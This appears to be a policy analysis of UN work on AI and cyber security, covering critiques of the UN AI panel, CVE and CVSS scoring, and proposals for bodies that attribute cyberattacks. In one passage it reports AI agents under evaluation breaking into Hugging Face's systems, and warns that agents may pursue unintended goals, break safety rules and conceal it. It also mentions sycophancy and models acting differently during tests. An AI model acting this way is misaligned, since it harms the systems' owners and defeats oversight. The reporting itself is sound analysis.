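### Who builds AI, and who owns it

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's description of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition said that humans set a system's objectives. The OECD removed the reference to humans in 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 restored only the idea that someone designs a system to have some autonomy. The panel's description mentions neither human objectives nor human design. Salvaggio fears that countries without their own AI researchers will adopt this way of thinking and lose sight of the companies they need to hold responsible. As an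 example, he cites the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a tendency to flatter their users. He argues that companies' training methods strengthened this tendency and that executives released the products anyway. He contrasts the panel with the IPCC, which readily names human activity as the cause of global warming.

Salvaggio is right about the definition and about that sentence, but he goes too far when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The panel attributes 91% of notable models in 2025 to private firms, and notes that these firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Bengio also said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate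 the speed and direction of AI development. Salvaggio also complains that the panel relies on benchmarks (standard tests) without admitting their limits, but the report lists limits straight after the scores.

The deeper disagreement is about deception. Salvaggio thinks it is a mistake to describe models as lying, because they produce text shaped by their training and the prompt. Even if that is true, a government that relies on tests needs to know whether a model behaves differently during them. The panel can report that behaviour and hold the developer responsible for it. A better definition would make the developer's responsibility harder to overlook.

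In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) credits the panel with describing how concentrated AI is. By the panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. McNeil objects to the remedies. The panel favours investment in local infrastructure, much of it private, and thinks a Global Fund on AI may help. But a domestic firm could build a data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. If the same companies contributed to the fund, it could deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce. McNeil faults the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control.

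The panel may not prescribe policy, but this defence is less persuasive because the panel has not kept to the rule. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also suggests that cheaper or easier access to companies' models might help local developers, though such access would tie them more closely to their suppliers. It lists competition law only among the subjects for deeper study. The panel could have compared several remedies and the evidence for each without exceeding its mandate. It does discuss one way to reduce dependence, which is to use models with downloadable weights, because the supplier cannot withdraw them. But it warns that users can also remove the safeguards from such models.

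### What happened in Geneva

The first Dialogue opened on 6 July, five days after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel an hour to present its findings, just before the governments' session.

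In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, 王 and 陈 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that the panel's work became an important reference for the discussions. They wrote that Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members, presented the findings on governance. He said that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its security and set standards, and that China was helping them through the UN. A Chinese diplomat might have said the same, although panel members serve in a personal capacity.

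The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs saw emerging convergence. Participants wanted to weigh AI's benefits against its risks and to build countries' capacity instead of merely giving them access. They also wanted to close the divides in computing power, data and skills, to protect human rights and especially children, and to cooperate more, with the UN as a meeting place.

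Much of this matches the panel's report, including the point about capacity and access. This overlap is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because developing countries wanted help with capacity long before the panel existed, and the General Assembly had already stressed it in the resolution. It is more revealing that none of the four areas covers the failings of safety tests or the risk of losing control of AI agents, although both were central to the panel's warning. Governments seem to have agreed most readily with the findings that matched what they already wanted.

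### Thematic briefs since July

In July the panel planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief instead assessed an incident over the summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

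In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to do so. All three were present in this case. The panel's immediate lesson is that people had neglected basic cyber security. It is more concerned that current training methods may give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

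The brief shows that the panel can respond to an event within a few months, faster than the IPCC or IPBES could complete a full assessment. It also comes close to exceeding the panel's mandate, because analysing a single recent incident is more like investigating an accident than reviewing research. Accident investigators can normally demand records, but the panel had no power to make OpenAI or Hugging Face hand over anything.

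A later brief, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which the UN Innovation Network listed on 20 November, is closer to what governments discussed in Geneva. The panel finds that a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for example by using tools designed for specific tasks in health or farming, but it recommends no single approach. It also reports that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data, and that countries can check for this with tests written by native speakers.

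The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, at the session that opens that September. The members' terms of office run until 2029.

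## What part do technical experts play in governing cyberspace?

The UN had expert groups on cyber security long before the General Assembly appointed its panel on AI, but most of their members were diplomats who spoke for the governments that had named them. The technical experts who find software flaws and clean up after attacks have had a small part in the UN talks, and in July 2026 states were still arguing about how many of them to let in. These experts matter far more outside the UN, where they run services that governments and companies use every day.

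### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 by proposing a binding agreement. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from a London defence institute, the proposal did not win consensus, and Russia then suggested a Group of Governmental Experts. The UN uses such groups to study difficult subjects and make recommendations to the Secretary-General. Six groups worked on cyber security between 2004 and 2021. States named each group's 15 to 25 members, who all had to agree on its recommendations. The first group failed because the United States objected, and the fifth failed in 2017.

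The expert groups worked much like arms control talks. The Russian who chaired the second group had long experience with strategic weapons, and the early ideas for building confidence came from Cold War agreements on conventional forces in Europe. Outsiders were not welcome. At a dinner for the negotiators in 2013, the host, from a large American technology company, asked whether anyone wished to speak, and nobody did. Some technical people did take part, however. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, says its members became involved in the expert groups, as individuals, in 2012.

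The 2015 group produced a list of eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in peacetime, and all later talks have built on it. For example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers use its territory. Two of the norms directly concern technical experts. States should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and they should not attack each other's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams to attack anyone.

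Later that year the General Assembly called on all states to follow the group's report, which gave governments an agreed standard for criticising one another but no agreed way to check who had broken it. RUSI calls the norms the high point of the UN talks, and explains that states could agree partly because the major powers had kept the hardest subjects out of the negotiations. The negotiators left out espionage and discussed offensive operations only in general terms. Later talks produced a checklist to help states carry out the norms, which includes steps as small as acknowledging receipt of a message.

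In December 2018 the Assembly opened the talks to every member state by creating an open-ended working group. The group began work in 2019 and ran alongside the last group of governmental experts for two years. *The New United Nations Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, from the Berlin think tank interface, describes this overlap as a split into competing tracks. A second open-ended group started in 2021 and held 11 sessions, according to the reporting service IISD. Opening the talks to every state probably made them more legitimate, but RUSI doubts that it made them more effective. Most countries are unlikely to fight each other in cyberspace, and the few that might do so have not held regular security talks for over a decade.

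In July 2025 the second open-ended group agreed by consensus on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold a week-long plenary and a week of meetings in two dedicated thematic groups. In the fifth year, a conference reviews the mechanism and decides which thematic groups to keep. The first review is in 2030.

One thematic group deals with specific security challenges and the other with capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack skills, staff or equipment. The mandates published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provide for experts to take part in both. The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead the discussion of emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the discussion of the basic capacities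 needed to protect it.

The Mechanism makes every decision by consensus, so a single state can block any of them. Delegates could not agree on an agenda for the plenary at the organisational session in March 2026, and they adopted one only in July after long consultations. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, from the EU-funded research project EU Cyber Direct, argues that permanence is also a drawback, because the Mechanism lacks the fixed end dates that pushed states in the open-ended groups to compromise.

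### Fifty organisations shut out

Companies, universities and campaign groups can attend the plenaries if they are accredited. They may speak in a session set aside for them, and after the states if there is time, but only states negotiate. Under the rules published by UNODA, any state can object to an applicant without giving a reason. The Chair then consults the objecting state for up to three months. She can ask the Mechanism to admit the applicant anyway, but that decision requires consensus, so the objecting state can block it. Successful applicants keep their accreditation for the whole five-year cycle.

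The first round of applications closed at the end of April 2026. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 92 organisations applied and states blocked 50 of them. Russia objected to 43. The Chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, consulted the eight objecting states, but none changed its position.

The two sides debated this on the first morning of the July plenary, and the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) provides a machine transcript. The EU's speaker counted 70 applicants instead of 92, perhaps by leaving out organisations that already had consultative status at the UN. If so, states turned away about 70% of the applicants without that status.

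Critics of the objections included Canada, the EU, the United States, Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Japan. They pointed out that states had agreed by consensus to use objections "judiciously", and that one country had made 43 objections. The American delegate compared the result to an agricultural convention without farmers. Kiribati's delegate accepted that any state may object, but said that small countries with few experts depend on the partners who had been excluded. New Zealand made a similar point about its isolation. Hakmeh and Kaspar, whose own organisations were among the 50, add that rich governments can call in their own companies and researchers.

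Russia's delegate replied that the modalities give every state the right to refuse an organisation, and that they require outside participants to be objective and apolitical. Russia said the organisations it rejected had either made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyberattacks or spread propaganda against particular countries. It also complained that other states had blocked Russian organisations. Nicaragua argued that groups which campaign against certain states can hardly be impartial. China supported the participation of non-governmental groups in principle and said the only question was whether they would respect the agreed procedure.

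RUSI argues for limiting who attends negotiations because states with advanced cyber forces do not want to discuss a basic part of their power in front of outsiders. It says two major cyber powers will not negotiate seriously if companies and campaigners are present, and it names China and Russia as the most resistant. If RUSI is right, more open talks would be better informed but might produce less agreement.

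Russia is right that the procedure allows what it did. Its reasons are harder to accept, because it applied one general description to 43 organisations and gave no evidence about any of them. Poland's delegate protested that the description does not fit one of them, a centre for cyber law at the University of Łódź. By contrast, when the EU blocked the Russian company Positive Technologies, it explained in writing that the company belongs to a group that is under EU sanctions and holds a licence administered by Russia's security service, the FSB. So the EU also thinks that an organisation's ties can disqualify it, but other states can check its reasons and dispute them.

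The loss of technical knowledge may be smaller than the critics suggest. Hakmeh and Kaspar write that most of the excluded organisations operate the systems under discussion, but the ones that delegates named were mostly research institutes and policy or legal groups. FIRST, the Internet Society and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, all got in and spoke at the July plenary. Independent researchers are the most likely to publish something a government dislikes, so excluding them may harm the body's credibility more than its technical knowledge.

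Organisations without accreditation can still submit papers and hold events, and a friendly delegation can pass on their findings. In July a German delegate recommended a comparison of how countries carry out confidence-building measures, and noted that its publisher, interface, had not been allowed to attend the meeting. Hakmeh and Kaspar object that such contributions tend to arrive after governments have settled their positions.

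### Who may brief the thematic groups?

The dispute has spread to the thematic groups, where outside experts are supposed to have a larger role. A speaker in another UN transcript summarised a plan under which the experts who brief a group could come from a pool nominated by states. Iran wants the pool to contain only people from accredited organisations. By blocking an organisation from the plenary, a state could then also keep that organisation's staff out of the briefings, even if another government had nominated them. China and Cuba also want the plenary's rules to apply to the groups.

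Canada, Britain, Colombia and others answer that the thematic groups are informal, so nobody needs accreditation to take part. Britain pointed out that unaccredited organisations had attended a meeting of the last open-ended group in May 2024. The wording supports them, since states agreed on accreditation for "substantive plenary sessions and review conferences" and did not mention the thematic groups there. But China has a point that if a group works under looser rules, states that dislike those rules may refuse to accept its conclusions in the plenary, and its meetings would then be little more than workshops. The plenary works by consensus, so China could block those conclusions itself.

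China's delegate also said that states should choose the topics first and then find experts on them, according to the UN transcript of the afternoon meeting. This would keep the briefings relevant, but it assumes that diplomats already know what to ask. The International Chamber of Commerce told the same plenary that companies are often the first to notice a new threat.

López went ahead with the pool. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), links to her September letter about the pool and her November letter with questions to guide the discussions. The practice the groups adopt in December will probably last, because EU Cyber Direct expects the next cycle to start from it.

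### How a software flaw gets a number

Technical experts outside the UN have built services that make much of everyday cyber security possible. Governments did not appoint most of them, so their groups are not expert bodies in the strict sense used so far, but states still depend on their judgements.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives every publicly disclosed software flaw its own identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started the catalogue in 1999. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number. For example, the flaw in a widely used logging program that caused an emergency in December 2021 is CVE-2021-44228.

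A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the software's maker or another organisation that can assign it an identifying number. More than 400 organisations have that authority, including Microsoft, Google, open-source projects and national response teams. If none of them covers the product, the researcher can go to MITRE. If the organisation decides the flaw is genuine, it reserves a number, often keeping the details private until a fix is ready. It then publishes a short record of the affected product and versions, with a description and a link. Security programs around the world can use the number to find computers that still need the fix.

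A defender with hundreds of unfixed flaws also needs to know which are the most serious. FIRST maintains the usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the assessor answers eight questions. They cover how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or an action by a user, whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and how badly it affects the secrecy, integrity and availability of data or services. Each answer has a fixed value. When the damage does not spread, two formulas combine them:

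- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × V × D × P × U, where V stands for the attacker's route, D for difficulty, P for the privileges needed and U for user action.

The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If there is no impact, the score is zero. Suppose an attacker can take over a system completely from the internet, easily, without an account and without tricking anyone. C, I and A are each 0.56, which gives an impact of 5.9. The other values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of 3.9. The total is 9.8, or "critical". If the attacker can reach the flaw only from the machine itself, V falls to 0.55 and the score to 8.4.

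Like the IPCC's confidence ratings, these scores let people compare findings from different authors. They are still expert judgements, and two assessors can rate the same flaw differently. The basic score also measures how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is, so a flaw with a lower score may be more urgent if criminals are already using it.

### One contract behind a global catalogue

People around the world use the CVE catalogue, but the US government has paid for it through a contract between MITRE and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, without a break in service.

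The scare showed that the catalogue's technical work was spread over hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries, while its money came from a single agency. Some board members announced a CVE Foundation to remove the programme from one government's control. Luxembourg's incident response centre started a decentralised numbering system. In May the EU's cyber security agency opened a European database that it had already been preparing under a 2022 EU law. In September CISA argued that the programme should remain a public service led by CISA, although it was willing to consider other sources of money.

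Each of these solutions has a drawback. A foundation would need donors, and the most likely donors are the companies whose products have flaws listed in the catalogue. Additional catalogues would protect users if the American one failed, but unless their entries referred to one another, they could recreate the confusion that CVE was meant to end. The European database reduces this problem by showing the CVE number next to its own.

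AI strains the system in a different way. France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that raised AI's effect on cyber threats in July, and UNIDIR's summary of that debate mentions the automated discovery of flaws. Numbering a flaw that AI has found takes little effort, but someone still has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and write a fix.

People were struggling to keep up with those steps before the newest AI models arrived. The programme published about 40,000 records in 2024, or about 110 a day. The US standards agency NIST, which adds scores and product details to the records in its own database, slowed this work sharply that February and built up a backlog of thousands of records. AI may help with checking and scoring as well as discovery, but if it speeds up discovery more, defenders will have longer lists of flaws and less guidance on which to fix first.

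### The people who respond to attacks

FIRST brings together teams that respond to cyberattacks. Its representative told the July plenary's session for outside organisations that it had 874 member teams in 118 countries, according to the UN transcript. They include national response teams, university teams and company teams that handle flaws in their employer's products. During an incident, members warn each other and coordinate their defences in real time, often through informal channels between people who already trust one another.

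This trust lets response teams work faster than diplomats could. A national team that sees an attack on its country's hospitals can ask a counterpart abroad to shut down the server behind it, without first establishing which government, if any, was responsible. FIRST asked states to keep this cooperation out of politics. The norm against attacking response teams serves the same purpose, and every state has an interest in keeping it, because any country may need help from another's team.

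FIRST and the other accredited organisations can also help states carry out what they have agreed. Mexico's delegate asked for practical guides that a developing country could use. In response, speakers named a manual on reporting flaws and securing supply chains, and an online library with 74 documents on the subject and details of about 100 past projects. Mexico already has 31 teams in FIRST. But the speaker from Chatham House, a London policy institute, pointed out that a guide is no use to a country without the staff to apply it.

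### Why is there no scientific panel on cyber risk?

Governments can look up flaws in the catalogue and get help from FIRST during an attack. Neither provides a regular assessment of what all the published research shows about cyber threats and which defences work, as the IPCC does for climate. Security companies publish annual reports on threats, but they mostly see their own customers' networks, and they also sell defences against those threats. The EU's cyber security agency also publishes an annual report, mainly about Europe.

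Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. Victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, companies treat what they know as a commercial asset, and intelligence services classify much of the rest. Scientists cannot say whether ransomware is getting worse if nobody knows what share of victims report it. For this reason, in 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress created, recommended a national bureau of cyber statistics. An international panel would need comparable figures from many countries.

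Politics is probably the larger obstacle. A useful assessment would have to describe who attacks whom, and much of the relevant research names governments. Russia gave that as a ground for rejecting organisations in 2026, so it would presumably reject a panel that relied on their work. The same objection applies even more strongly to proposals for an international body to attribute attacks. Other powers also have reasons to be wary. Governments keep some software flaws secret to use in their own operations, and RUSI thinks no major power is willing to give up offensive operations. RUSI also argues that leaders feel little pressure to negotiate seriously because cyberattacks have never frightened them as the Cuban missile crisis did.

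The General Assembly created a panel on AI despite secrecy and rivalry, but it first excluded military uses. A cyber panel with a similar exclusion could still usefully study ransomware, accidental outages, insecure software and how well particular defences work. Much of the evidence on these subjects concerns crime and careless engineering, which every government says it wants to reduce. However, the Global Mechanism exists for states to discuss how they behave towards each other, and the panel would not cover most of that behaviour.

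The UN Panel on AI already covers a small part of cybersecurity, as its brief on the Hugging Face break-in showed. It can assess how AI helps criminal hackers, but it has no reason to study attacks that don't involve AI.

Two proposals at the July plenary would supply some of what is missing. Brazil suggested that the thematic group on capacity-building start by reviewing the strengths and weaknesses of existing programmes and recommend improvements, though this review would not assess the threat itself. The Kenya ICT Action Network, a digital policy group, asked for a formal channel to collect data from people who deal with attacks directly, especially in developing countries, but its proposal would not appoint anyone to evaluate that data.

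A full assessment panel would have a better chance if it started outside the Global Mechanism, because one state could veto the panel, its mandate or any of its members inside the Mechanism. The General Assembly can decide by vote, as it did when it appointed the UN Panel's members over two objections. It could set up a cyber security panel the same way, although states that voted against it might refuse to supply data or discuss its findings.

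## Could an international body establish who carried out a cyberattack?

Attribution means establishing which person, group or state carried out a cyber operation. A scientific panel on cyber risk could leave attribution out. Several proposals since 2014 would create an international body to do it. Independent experts can do much of this work, as the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics shows, but governments have never given an international body a general mandate for it.

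### From machines to governments

Investigators usually look for the machines behind an attack, then the people who operated them, then whoever was ultimately responsible. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, takes this scheme from the security scholar Herbert Lin.

To find the machines used in a cyberattack, investigators need the victim's logs, copies of the malicious software (malware) and the network addresses it contacted. An address proves little by itself, because attackers route their traffic through computers in other countries.

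To identify the operators, analysts compare the tools, servers and habits in one attack with those in earlier attacks. Working hours, language and choice of targets can also help. The comparison requires records that go back years, and it often yields a nickname for a group instead of anyone's real name. Companies may also use different nicknames for the same group. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a group that some researchers link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. CrowdStrike called it Fancy Bear, FireEye called it APT28 and Microsoft called it Strontium.

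Connecting the operators to a government is the hardest part. A hacker might be a serving officer, a contractor, or a freelancer whom the state encourages or tolerates, and technical traces rarely show which. Investigators need evidence of orders, pay or employment, which may come from intercepted messages or informants. They also look for a motive. *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut, 2023) argues that governments are best placed to investigate this link.

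A private company has established who carried out a cyberattack at least once. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a long campaign of industrial spying to control servers in China, then to a hacker calling himself "ugly gorilla", whom it identified as Wang Dong, and finally to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China called the accusation groundless, and the head of a rival firm complained that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits.

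### The attack on the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the computers supporting the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, people could not print their tickets, and reporters lost wifi. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, used them to spread, deleted files and made computers hard to restart.

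The malware contained clues to several culprits, which Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, by Cisco's security researchers, set out later that month:

- Some clues pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The malware erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a Lazarus tool did. It also looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and the thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank had used one called evtchk.bat.
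- Others pointed to China. The malware shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a group called APT3, but that tool was based on a program anyone can download. A function for making encryption keys had previously appeared only in the malware of another group, APT10.
- The malware also spread in much the same way as NotPetya, a destructive attack of June 2017 that Britain blamed on the GRU. It contained unused fragments of public code for an exploit that NotPetya had used, perhaps as another false trail.

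Talos concluded that nobody could attribute the attack from the malware alone.

Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky then found what looked like proof against North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called the "Rich header", of the components used to build a program. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, explains that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program. The header indicated that the wiper was built with Visual Studio 6, but the wiper referred to a Windows component released after that version and used start-up code from Visual Studio 2010. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky also found a copy of the wiper, apparently built in a hurry after the attack, with a header that looked genuine.

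The forgery made North Korea a less likely culprit but did not identify the real one. The journalist Andy Greenberg described on the podcast Darknet Diaries how Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, set the malware aside and studied the infected Word documents that the attackers had emailed to their targets months earlier. Matonis found similar documents aimed at Ukrainian activists, companies and government agencies. He then traced the web addresses that the documents contacted, and every server those addresses had used, until he reached a domain he recognised from an FBI warning. The hackers who broke into American state election systems in 2016 had used the same domain. In July 2018 an American indictment blamed the election hacking on Unit 74455 of the GRU.

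No government publicly blamed Russia for the Olympic attack until October 2020, 32 months after it happened. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) names six officers of Unit 74455. It accuses Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer, and three of the others of preparing or sending deceptive emails to people connected with the Games. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), published the day the charges became public, put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95% or more. It added that the GRU had tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers. No court has tested the charges, and the six officers are presumed innocent.

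American prosecutors present the attack as revenge for the suspension of Russia's Olympic committee on 5 December 2017 over doping. By their dates, the hackers began preparing the emails about a month before the suspension and the malware attack the day before it. Revenge could still have been the motive, since the doping inquiry had been running for more than a year, but the dates suggest that the hackers did not wait for the verdict. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment also includes details that no outside analyst could have taken from the malware. For example, shortly after the attack the hackers logged into a server in Moscow to look for news about one of the Games' timekeeping companies.

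### Who should belong to an attribution body?

Proponents of an international body want attributions to be both more accurate and more believable. Davis and colleagues found that investigators had no common method or scale for rating their confidence. Governments tended to withhold their evidence, and companies had a commercial reason to publish quickly. Most public attributions come from outside government. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 in a database of state-sponsored operations. Private actors alone, including news organisations, attributed 48 of them, governments alone attributed 15, and both attributed seven. Nobody publicly attributed the other 12.

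In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a council of states that would attribute cyberattacks serious enough to count as armed conflict and settle the resulting disputes. This body's findings could lead to enforcement. *International Accountability Mechanisms* (Kenny, 2020) reports that the researcher Dany Efrony called the plan impractical at a workshop. It would need a treaty and consensus among states, and states that could agree on those would have little need for such a body.

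In 2016, Microsoft proposed an attribution body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft calls for UN-type body to attribute big cyberattacks*, experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine an attack, and their peers would review the analysis. Microsoft's later proposal, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, instead describes a non-governmental organisation that would use technology firms' expertise to investigate only major attacks, such as those on power, water or financial clearing systems. The organisation could consult government experts, but governments could not veto its reports.

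The RAND study, which Microsoft also funded, went further and proposed excluding states from membership. Davis and colleagues argued that states often will not show their evidence, that they make accusations for political purposes, and that they would steer the body away from their own operations. RAND's consortium would have 20 to 40 experts, with small teams investigating each case. Only a victim could request an investigation. The members would choose which requests to accept, and Davis and colleagues suggested letting a minority take up a case, as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can.

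In *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, Droz and Stauffacher (2018) of the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace proposed a network in which governments, as well as companies, universities and civil society groups, would each analyse an attack separately and then review one another's work. They rejected the nuclear agency as a model because cyber weapons are much easier to hide than nuclear weapons.

At an ICT4Peace workshop in 2019, academics and companies discussed a network that would exclude governments. Its members would agree on an incident to investigate and spend up to a year establishing the facts, but each would decide for itself whether to accuse anyone. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that campaigns for independent attribution, supported the idea but argued that the network should also issue joint conclusions, because governments and companies could otherwise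 quote the agreed facts selectively.

| Proposal | Members | Evidence | Output | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | Data and expertise from states and companies | Attribution by consensus and a ruling on the dispute | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Technical traces and attackers' methods | Peer-reviewed analysis, published in some cases | None |
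| RAND, 2017 | Experts from companies, universities and research organisations | The victim's data and anything others volunteer | Public finding with a level of confidence | None |
| ICT4Peace, 2018 | Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups | Whatever each member can collect | Separate analyses reviewed by other members | None |
| University and industry network, 2019 | Universities and security companies | Members' own research | Agreed facts, with joint conclusions if the Internet Governance Project has its way | None |

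Russian researchers have also proposed an international cyber court for conflicts between governments. So interest in a neutral judge extends beyond the West, although the Russian version depends more on states.

None of these plans gives companies much reason to take part. Grindal and colleagues point out that the leading security firms can already investigate as well as most states and would presumably want payment. Governments could provide the money but might not want to fund an organisation that could expose their own spies.

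### Secret evidence

Intelligence agencies may hold the best evidence but usually will not reveal how they obtained it. Talos warned in 2018 that organisations with intercepted communications or human sources might be the least willing to share what they knew.

Davis and colleagues reply that many investigations do not need government intelligence, and cite Mandiant's work on China. If the consortium could not reach a confident finding without such intelligence, it would say so. States could also volunteer evidence, and the consortium would decide whether to use it.

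The Olympic attack largely supports this reply. Matonis started from a document in a public malware collection and linked the attackers to those who had hacked American election systems. An independent body could have published that link in 2018, and the proof that somebody had forged the evidence against North Korea. It probably could not have named the military unit without help from the American government, and certainly could not have named the officers who wrote the code.

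A harder problem, raised by a commenter on an earlier Internet Governance Project post, is that investigators sometimes need a court order to get records from an unwilling company, and a body without states cannot issue one. The consortium and the networks have no answer except to ask for cooperation.

Governments also open their accusations to criticism when they keep their evidence secret. In 2021 the United States and its allies accused Chinese state hackers of exploiting Microsoft's email servers. China replied that the technical details the Americans had released were not a complete chain of evidence. Kuehn and colleagues have little sympathy for China's position, but they accept that a lack of evidence is a fair ground for criticism.

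### Should governments keep the choice to accuse?

A government that knows who attacked it may prefer not to say so publicly, because it wants to protect its sources, respond covertly, or avoid the pressure to act that follows an accusation. When Davis and colleagues wrote in 2017, the United States had not publicly accused China of stealing millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, although China was widely believed to be responsible.

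The Internet Governance Project answers that who carried out an attack is a factual question, though announcing the answer may have political effects. This is true, but the objection remains, because an independent body that published its findings could force a government to respond to an attack it would rather have handled quietly. RAND's rule that only victims can request an investigation helps when the victim is a government, but a private company that was attacked could start an investigation against its government's wishes.

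Victims may not want an investigation. Microsoft acknowledged in 2016 that a company might keep quiet about an attack because the attacker would change its methods if it knew it had been detected, or because the attacking state was a customer. Davis and colleagues propose that the body offer confidentiality agreements and let victims decide whether to apply. Some victims do cooperate. Kaspersky's analysts, for example, had administrator access to an affected server in a Pyeongchang hotel. But relying on voluntary applications might make the cases one-sided. Western companies would probably apply more often than Iranian ministries, and the body would then accuse Russia and China far more often than the United States. Its members could reduce suspicion of bias by accepting a well-founded complaint against a Western state early on.

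### What if the body got it wrong?

A false accusation could lead to sanctions or retaliation against an innocent state. It also helps the guilty state, which can cite the mistake when it denies later accusations. The Olympic attackers seem to have wanted this kind of mistake. An analyst who had stopped at the matching header would have blamed North Korea.

The proposals include several safeguards against error. In RAND's consortium, members outside the investigating team would look for flaws in its findings, and each finding would carry a level of confidence. Droz and Stauffacher want other capable experts to be able to repeat every published analysis. Investigators would also take their time, which makes errors less likely, but a government in a crisis might retaliate long before the report came out. Participants at the workshop that Kenny summarised did not expect a new body to help with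 an immediate response.

The body would also have to decide how much proof is enough. Yael Ronen told the same workshop that the International Court of Justice has no fixed scale but seems to demand stronger proof for graver accusations. In cases about the use of force, it has asked for "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a balance of probabilities. Most cyber operations fall well short of a use of force, so Ronen thought a balance of probabilities might suit them. That standard could be enough for a public report but would be too low to justify countermeasures, which are lawful only if the accused state really was responsible for an unlawful act.

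States and companies already accuse others of cyberattacks, often with less outside review than any of these bodies would provide. An international body would probably make fewer mistakes, but each mistake could do more damage because more governments would believe it.

### The chemical weapons investigators

The nearest working example is the Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's earlier Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint body with the UN did name culprits, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators. Russia, Iran and Syria opposed the decision, but no state has a veto in the OPCW.

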